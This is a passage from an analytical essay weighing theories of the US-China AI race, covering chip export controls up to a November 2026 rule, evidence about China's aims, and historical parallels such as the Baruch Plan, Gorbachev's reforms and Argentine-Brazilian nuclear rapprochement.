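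The argument was still in use in 2026. In August Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September Trump played down calls for an AI slowdown and said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Earlier in the year Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to ask for more international cooperation on AI regulation. The head of the American Edge Project responded that American lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

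These speakers may be right, but their argument depends on assumptions they seldom state. A rule would have to slow American companies enough to matter, and more than China's own regulations slow Chinese companies. Chinese companies would also have to keep advancing with fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's estimate that following the Americans removes about half of the American lead makes this last assumption doubtful.

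Trump's adviser David Sacks drew a similarly quick conclusion in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day that DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality surprised Americans. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes the order as imposing basic safety reporting requirements. R1 showed that a Chinese company was close behind, but it did not show that the order had slowed anyone down.

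### Officials with reasons of their own

The most important American measure does not fit the view that industry captured the government. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The controls cost American chip companies sales in a large market.

According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, several of the people who did the key work on the controls had connections to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, or the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. People with that background already knew that advanced AI might be dangerous, without hearing it from a chip company. Talk of an "AI cold war" likewise comes largely from state actors and policy commentators,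 according to He and Heeks. These groups regard AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. He and Heeks also report the criticism that the narrative promotes commercial interests.

In January 2025 Axios reported that senior Biden officials had told its reporters on background that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". These private remarks are better evidence of what the officials believed than a speech would be, because they were less useful for winning votes or contracts. But officials who talk to reporters on background are still trying to influence coverage.

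A defender of the domestic-interests view can point to links between these officials and the industry. Open Philanthropy, which funded the Washington research centre, had also given $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. But a foundation that fears a catastrophe is in a different position from a contractor that wants a sale. If an interest means only caring how things turn out, everyone in politics has one and the view explains nothing. The view is more informative when it concerns gains, such as profits, budgets and promotions, that people would receive even if the threat were imaginary.

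Officials and agencies can gain from the race too. A department gets more staff and money for dealing with a great danger than a small one. But many security specialists have taken positions that brought them no obvious reward. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes their anger when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. They were opposing both the president and one of the world's most valuable companies.

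### An industry on both sides of the chip controls

The companies disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants tighter export controls. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stricter controls. Sacks argued that the United States was better off with Chinese AI running on American chips than on Chinese ones.

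Each company's position matches its business. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese models and would gain if their developers had fewer chips. This supports the claim that interests shape what companies say about the race, but it counts against the simpler claim that the industry as a whole wanted a rivalry and brought it about. Logrolling does not remove this objection, because the German navy could have its fleet while the landowners had their tariffs, but Washington cannot both allow and block the sale of the same chip to China.

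American policy has gone back and forth accordingly. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China, while Trump's let Nvidia sell it first the H20 and later the more powerful H200. A government certain that the winner of the race would dominate the loser would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips. Domestic interests can explain this inconsistency more easily than a steady fear of China can, but they are not the only explanation. Sacks wants to keep China dependent on American suppliers, which is a strategic reason that a realist might accept. Several of Trump's advisers also doubt that AGI is close, so they have less reason to deny China chips.

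### Whether the talk changes decisions

Both administrations spoke of winning a race with China but drew opposite conclusions about whether to sell it chips, so the narrative cannot have determined that choice. It may still limit which choices officials consider. An official can defend either selling or withholding chips as a way to win, but would find it much harder to defend a joint slowdown that way.

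Recent votes suggest that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, was exaggerating when she told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the warnings about China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection in the veto message was that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though Cruz had championed the ban and its supporters had invoked China.

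Votes have many causes, so an experiment would be a cleaner test. The best-known one is now old. It was part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the other three each read a different short news article. In the first article, a national security official urged the country to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

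Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and support for one was almost uncorrelated with support for the other.

The call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect on support for either policy. Only the article with the Musk quotation showed an effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article carried a similar warning about war but had no such effect, and the Musk result could be due to chance. Three articles and two questions give six comparisons, so even if none of the articles had any effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the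 usual 5% test.

The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so Zhang and Dafoe were testing what happens when people hear more about a race after hearing that one has begun, not whether race talk creates support for racing. The participants were ordinary citizens, not officials, and they read only one short article, which is little exposure compared with years of speeches and advertisements. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on the race narrative in 2025 or 2026, since AI became a daily political subject. Claims about how the narrative affects people today therefore rest mostly on observation.

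Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies, making strategic decisions under pressure as the technology advances. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. They found that races destabilised the simulated world and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

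The rules have players lead rival teams, so the rivalry is there from the start, and the results aren't evidence that people race even without lobbyists urging them on. The results are also the impressions of people who ran the games, and there was no comparison group that played by the same rules with a different story. A proper test would randomly give half the groups a briefing that described AI as a race, and the other half the same facts without the word "race".

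One reported episode suggests that talk of a race also affects people in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, but it illustrates how a false narrative could become true. Chinese leaders who had no plan to race might start because they expected the Americans to.

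The Cambridge collection warns of this outcome. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary, the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who leads the project behind the essays, accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI, but she objects to calling this an arms race because she thinks the term encourages nationalism, reduces opportunities for collaboration and sidelines countries such as Britain. Her argument benefits people who want Britain to have more influence over AI, much as the opposite argument benefits American contractors.

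### How much to discount an interested witness

If OpenAI, Palantir or Scale AI gains from fear of China, its warnings are weak evidence, because it would probably give them whether or not they were true. The fear could still be justified. British aircraft makers profited from warnings about Germany in the 1930s, and those warnings were right.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is racing to superintelligence. A company that wants a contract would warn of this 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so its warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 51%. If an analyst with nothing to gain would give the same warning 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, hearing it from the analyst should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an official can learn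 almost nothing from many warnings if all of them come from people who would have given them anyway.

Reassuring statements deserve the same skepticism. Nvidia would play down the danger of selling chips to China whether or not the danger was real. The Chinese government would probably deny racing for dominance even if it were, since an alarmed United States would restrict China's supplies further. A statement is more credible if it harms the speaker's interests. If Nvidia warned that its Chinese customers were helping to build a superintelligence for the state, officials would have good reason to believe it.

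## Whether China is racing, and whether American measures pushed it to

Each of the four views has implications for predictions about China's behavior. If constructivists are right, American measures should have hardened China's aims in AI. Realists expect a country as strong as China to end its dependence on American suppliers whatever Washington does. Rationalists expect Chinese leaders to have kept the same aims throughout, but to have spent more on substitutes once the chip controls showed that the United States would exploit their dependence. The domestic-interests view, as applied to AI, is mostly about Washington. It predicts that controls will track disputes between companies and departments more closely than events in China.

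Constructivists, realists and rationalists would all expect China to make more of its own chips after the American export controls of 2022, so the fact that it did doesn't support one theory over the others. Chinese leaders' plans from before the controls, and their response when Washington relaxed them, are more useful evidence.

### What the government and the companies want

A country can want a large AI industry without racing to reach the most advanced AI first. China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its numerical targets were for the size of the industry, which was to pass 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by the same year. In August 2025 the State Council added "AI Plus", a programme for applying AI across the economy. It aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

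Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of the race narrative, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. They saw no sign of a state project like the Manhattan Project. Both want more cooperation with China. They wrote before the much stronger models of 2026, which may have changed some views in Beijing.

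Some official statements do suggest that China is racing to build AGI, but their wording is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. A month later Beijing's city government published measures to promote it. The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any modern chatbot, so it does not show that the Politburo had superintelligence in mind.

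Chinese experts have discussed superintelligence more openly than officials have, often as a danger. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. When the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 on access to "American super intelligence technology", Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman complaining about the treatment of China's "high-tech industries". One press briefing is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the government seeing AI mainly as an industry.

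The heads of Chinese companies sound more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence the final goal. Executives talk this way partly to attract investors and engineers. Liang had less reason to, since his hedge fund paid for DeepSeek and he was not seeking outside money at the time. So at least one Chinese company was probably trying to build AGI while the government concentrated on getting factories and hospitals to use AI.

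Phenomenal World put China's expected AI spending for 2025 at $98 billion, compared with $320 billion in capital spending by four American companies. Bank of America, which estimated the same total for China, attributed more than half of it to the government. In the United States, private AI investment alone came to $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

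Chinese companies cannot buy chips that Washington refuses to sell them, so low spending does not prove that China's aims are modest. Xi Jinping's attempt to slow AI investment is stronger evidence against a race. Officials feared a glut like the one in electric cars, and many new data centres stood partly idle. If Xi had believed that the winner of a race would dominate the loser, he would probably have accepted some waste.

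### What the gap in models can show

In the spring of 2026, the American standards institute's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged eight months behind the best publicly released American models on a suite of benchmarks. In the same month, the Stanford index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different test, had put it at about 15% early in the year, so estimates can differ more than fivefold even when both are percentages.

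Estimates of China's lag in months also depend on how the analyst measures it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models score 50 in January and 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in October. The lag is nine months if the analyst compares the Chinese model with the January model, and three months if the comparison is with the July model. A line drawn between the two American scores reaches 55 in April, which makes the lag six months.

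Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This figure compares open models with closed ones and leaves out closed Chinese models, so it does not measure the gap between China and the United States. People sometimes read it that way because many leading open models are Chinese.

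These figures don't show what China is trying to do. A company that is eight months behind may be racing with too few chips, or it may have decided that following is cheaper. How Chinese companies release models is somewhat more informative. With government support, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published some of their best models for anyone to copy. Publishing makes sense for companies that are behind and want users and goodwill, but it would be an odd choice for a country that expected a small lead to be decisive. The companies could still stop publishing if they caught up.

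### Controls, countermeasures and pauses

The United States gave military reasons for its October 2022 chip controls. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said that China used such chips for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. One official also gave as a reason that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", a goal from its 2017 plan.

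China first responded publicly to American chip export controls with criticism and a legal complaint. Its Commerce Ministry called the controls "scientific and technological hegemony" and, in the same statement, welcomed Washington's removal of nine Chinese companies from a trade watch list (Liu, 2022, *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*). Two months later, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, calling this a way to defend its "legitimate interests" (Inquirer Business, 2022, *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*).

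In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, citing its own national security. That October the United States tightened its rules on chip exports to close loopholes and limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage", in the words of the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Chinese ministry accused the Americans of overstretching the concept of national security and of "unilateral bullying", BusinessToday (2023) reported.

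The exchange sharpened on 2 December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced rules to impair China's production of chips for advanced weapons and for AI with military uses. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It again cited national security, though The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation. China was in a strong position because it produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. China's controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 followed President Trump's worldwide tariffs, so AI was at most part of the reason for them.

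In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration relaxed the controls and let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, the word reminded Chinese officials of the British opium trade and angered them so much that they told companies not to buy the chip, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Constructivists can cite this as a case where what the offer meant to Chinese officials mattered more than the chip itself. But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei's chips, and Lutnick may have given it an excuse to turn Nvidia's away. A rationalist would add that Lutnick had announced that the United States wanted China to stay dependent, which was a good reason to refuse.

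Which side started a given round of restrictions depends on where the observer begins counting. Phenomenal World presents China's sweeping rare earth controls of early October 2025 as a refusal to follow Trump's relaxation of chip controls. But ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, so Chinese officials could present their own move as a response. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule for a year, and China suspended its minerals ban for about as long.

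In January 2026 the United States agreed to consider sales of the H200, a better chip than the H20, case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits each product's shipments to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The seller must also show that no American order will be delayed, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The agency said the change was needed to maintain "technological superiority" and to keep China's computing power below America's. A Chinese official would read this as a decision about how far behind China should be.

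### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. A developer in Hangzhou might train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. The agency had earlier advised that a company selling computing power this way was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

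The new rule closes much of this route. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far less than the clusters that train leading models. Data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials think resellers there may pass them on. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

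Washington said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, but its timing had a lot to do with American politics. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) connects the rule with a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late, and Commerce then announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. This is good evidence for the domestic-interests view of the rule's timing, but weaker evidence about its purpose, since many members of Congress had wanted to close the loophole for over a year.

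China's Foreign Ministry first called the rule "typical economic coercion", and its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later, after Xi had received Trump in Shenzhen, China extended the pause on its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". The American analyst Bonnie Glaser was more cautious, noting in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the pause was short and roughly matched the end of the tariff truce, and that China still banned exports for American military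 use.

In December 2024 China answered new chip rules within a day. Its restraint in 2026 may reflect how people in Beijing understood the new rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong attributed the rule to domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* said that Chinese officials saw the same divisions, which gave them a reason to preserve their relationship with Trump. If so, China's response depended on whom Beijing blamed, as a constructivist would expect. A realist could answer that China was saving its leverage over minerals for the trade talks in January. So far the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

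### Whether the controls created the rival

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, mid-2025) that American chip controls pushed China to race. He traces the controls to "compute governance", the idea of managing AI by managing access to chips. Its supporters first worried about misuse by anyone, but around 2021 and 2022 they came to focus on China. He says the controls drove Huawei to rebuild a whole chip supply chain inside China, while DeepSeek showed that they could not stop Chinese companies from making advanced models. Triolo calls the resulting arms race to AGI a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He fears it could end in an attack on data centres, or in a Chinese move against Taiwan if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI.

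*Made in China 2025*, the 2015 industrial plan, is the best evidence against him. It called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. The chip controls came seven years after the plan, so they cannot have prompted it. China released its AI plan in 2017, when, according to Phenomenal World, it was already moving aggressively to become self-sufficient. Huawei released its first Ascend AI chips in 2019.

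The United States was restricting some chip sales to China even before the industrial plan appeared in 2015. A month earlier, it had stopped Intel from supplying chips for a Chinese supercomputer. Chinese ministries had been working on the plan for more than two years by then, so the Intel decision cannot have caused it, though it may have made the plan look wise. American measures against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 gave China further reasons to want its own chips, before anyone restricted AI chips specifically.

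But in 2021, six years after the 2015 plan, factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about a sixth of the chips the country used, according to the research firm IC Insights. Chinese AI companies had little reason to support self-reliance while they could buy Nvidia's chips, which were better than domestic ones. After the American controls of October 2022, they could no longer count on getting Nvidia's chips, and Huawei gained customers that the government had struggled to find for it. The controls probably did more than the plan to win private companies' support for self-reliance.

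After October 2022, China also took steps that neither plan had called for. It banned mineral exports to the United States, told its companies to refuse American chips, and required chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment in new capacity. The export ban was a countermeasure, and the other two steps were harsher ways to pursue a goal China already had. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, calls the pattern a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage.

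The list does not include a state programme to reach superintelligence first. Triolo himself describes the leading Chinese developers as civilian companies working on civilian applications, which is hard to reconcile with an arms race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke did not find China racing in 2025, which suggests that the prophecy had not fulfilled itself. The controls seem to have worsened the rivalry over chips and minerals without producing the race that many Americans feared. They could still produce it if Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

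This evidence partly supports the constructivist view. Chinese leaders decided to lead in AI and to depend less on foreign chips before the United States restricted AI chips, so those aims did not come from interaction over AI. Interaction played a much larger part in the hostility of the later measures and in companies' willingness to go along with them. Rationalists can explain most of the same facts by saying that China's aims did not change while its trust in American suppliers collapsed.

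### What a secret programme would leave in public view

All of this evidence concerns what China has announced or what outsiders have noticed. A secret programme would be kept out of national plans and company interviews, so how strongly the lack of evidence counts against one depends on how likely outsiders were to find it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China has such a programme, and a 50% chance that outsiders would have noticed it if it existed. Having seen no sign of one, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 5%.

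A large secret AI project in China would be easier to notice than a small one. China has about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a project as large as those of the leading American companies would have to take chips from Alibaba, Tencent and others, whose engineers would probably complain. A small team looking for better algorithms would need far fewer chips and could stay hidden for years.

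Researchers can also reveal a secret programme when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. Chinese AI companies still publish detailed papers and release many of their models. If their best researchers stopped publishing or left for undisclosed employers, foreign governments would have reason to worry. But the companies might only be protecting trade secrets.

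## Whether past rivalries changed through interaction

American and Chinese officials have treated AI as a contest for only about a decade, so that contest provides little evidence on whether interaction can end a rivalry. Four older cases provide more. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic weapons. About forty years later, they ended the Cold War. Argentina and Brazil gave up a nuclear competition and began to inspect each other's plants. The United States also spent about four decades drawing China into trade and international institutions, and Americans still argue about the results.

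### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with military uses. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the agency would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

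Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their uranium and of their technical progress, and that Washington wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Moscow proposed instead that all parties destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council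 kept the plan from going further.

A constructivist would start the story earlier, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it. Roosevelt kept the project secret, but Stalin learned of it from spies. By 1946 the two governments had quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran, the Americans had discovered the spying, and Truman had cut off wartime aid. These actions gave each side reason to see the other's plan as a trap. On this view, the same proposal might have done better in 1944.

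The evidence about Stalin makes that doubtful. In August 1945 he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but the historian David Holloway thinks he mainly wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly (*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Wilson Center). Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American officials also had a strong reason to keep theirs. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, they were sending their soldiers home and saw the Soviet troops in Europe as a threat.

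Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many separate causes that removing one would probably have changed nothing. We therefore cannot learn from this case how much mistrust mattered by itself. They think only large changes might have rescued control, such as equal military power on both sides or Stalin's death in 1945. Secretary of State James Byrnes did change course, however. He began as a hawk but turned to cooperation when he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. This is the kind of change rationalists expect, since he had learned something about the weapon and could have changed course without thinking any better of Stalin.

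### How the chance closed

Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall attributes the difficulty of giving up such a weapon partly to the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a society could still control it easily, but people disagree about whether it is dangerous. By the time they agree, they have built institutions around it that make it very hard to remove.

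The other part concerns how people weigh rare disasters. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Rendall argues that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer but the eventual one far worse. Suppose deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8%, which may seem acceptable in exchange for peace. Over a century, far longer than any president serves, the risk is about 63%. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems.

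He thinks AI may go the same way, because making it safe could be a long, messy process in which each further step seems worth the risk. Entrenchment might also come sooner with AI, because companies already earn money from it in most industries, whereas nuclear technology in the 1940s had little economic value and belonged to governments.

The argument is less encouraging about early action than it may sound. If leaders can control a technology easily only while they doubt that it is dangerous, they may be unwilling to act early. Rendall himself says that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

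Identity may make the lock-in worse. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that relying on nuclear weapons has become a routine that gives states a stable international identity, even though it conflicts with their idea of themselves as decent societies. Some agreements were still possible. Hatz describes work that contrasts the failure of the Baruch Plan with the relative success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then both superpowers had large arsenals and a common interest in keeping other countries from building them, and they could agree on that without giving up their own.

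### Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and he did not resume them for about eighteen months, although the United States continued testing. In 1987 he and President Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a class of land-based missiles. A year later he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

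Wendt saw this as a deliberate attempt to change an identity. *Construtivismo e o final da guerra fria*, a Brazilian study, uses his 1992 account to divide the history into four stages. In the first, agreement at home about the country's role breaks down. Soviet leaders had shared Lenin's view that capitalist and socialist states were bound to clash. Wendt thought they gave up this view because the Soviet Union could not keep up with the West and because Western governments had reassured them that the West would not invade.

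Leaders then re-examine their ideas about both sides, including whether their own conduct has helped make the other hostile. Next, the state tries what Wendt calls altercasting, which means treating its rival as though it already had the role the state wants it to play. Gorbachev treated the West as a partner in security and withdrew forces that it feared, which made it harder for Western leaders to keep describing the Soviet Union as an enemy. Finally, the rival has to reciprocate, or the conciliatory state will probably give up.

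Some of the new ideas came from abroad. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), traced them to decades of meetings between Soviet and Western scientists, such as the Pugwash conferences on arms control. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place American earthquake sensors near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although Soviet governments had long resisted foreign monitoring on their territory. Evangelista argues that the centralised Soviet system helped the scientists once the leader listened to them, because he could change policy quickly. The same system made it easy for a leader who was not interested to shut them out.

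Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give a more material explanation of the Soviet retreat in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01). Soviet growth had been slowing for years, and the armed forces took a far larger share of the economy than in the United States. Western companies had begun to develop and make advanced products across many countries, while the Soviet Union was largely cut off from these networks. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that retreat was the most likely response to such pressure, regardless of which ideas were popular. They point out that many conservatives in the army and the party who disliked Gorbachev's ideas accepted cuts because they saw no way to pay for the rivalry.

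Robert English replied in 2002 that Soviet leaders could have responded to economic decline in other ways, such as stricter discipline at home and a more modest retreat abroad. He thought Brooks and Wohlforth relied too much on what the conservatives said afterwards, when they had reason to present themselves as realistic. The reformers' ideas were also older than the crisis, as many of them had formed their views through reading and contacts that became possible after Stalin's death, while the economy was still growing well.

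The timing supports English, because Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to early 1985, faced much the same economic troubles and did not retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that the decline took time to become undeniable. The Politburo would also probably not have tolerated Gorbachev's concessions if the economy had been booming. Decline probably explains why Soviet leaders needed a change, and the new ideas explain much of why they chose to retreat.

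Chip controls have so far pushed China to build substitutes. American supporters of the controls might find support in Brooks and Wohlforth, since exclusion from foreign technology helped weaken the Soviet Union, but China has a far stronger economy than the Soviet Union did and trades with nearly every country.

The case shows that two heavily armed states can stop treating each other as enemies within a few years, with no authority above them. It is weaker evidence of how long the change lasts. In an earlier article, Rendall argues that NATO expanded towards Russia's borders instead of returning Moscow's gestures, and that the wars in Kosovo and Iraq deepened Russian disillusionment. He also blames Vladimir Putin, whose attacks on Ukraine wrecked what was left of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its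 expiry left them without such limits for the first time in more than fifty years, according to Messmer's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026).

Constructivists can explain the renewed rivalry between Russia and the West by saying that the West never fully reciprocated, while realists can say that Russia resumed competing once it had the means. The Soviet Union also broke up in 1991, so the government that had changed its mind no longer existed.

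### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil had military governments, and both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. Each later built a plant to enrich uranium outside international inspection. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if the plant enriches it much further, a bomb.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve before either country returned to civilian rule. In 1979 they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 their military rulers signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant before announcing it publicly in 1983, and Brazil did the same before announcing its own success in 1987. The civilian presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney then visited each other's once-secret plants. In 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil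 publicly closed a deep shaft at an air force base, which the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Both countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The sequence fits Wendt's account well. Advance notice and visits gave each side repeated evidence about the other, and the two governments came to see each other as partners with a shared grievance against the nuclear powers. Formal inspection came near the end, after eleven years of smaller steps. If the governments had insisted on full verification first, they would not have been able to sign an agreement in 1980.

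A realist would answer that Argentina and Brazil had little rivalry to end. They had not fought each other since the 1850s, and Brazil's economy had grown so much larger than Argentina's that it was largely settled which would lead the region. Neither had a nuclear weapon, and Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that Argentina's leaders had never wanted one.

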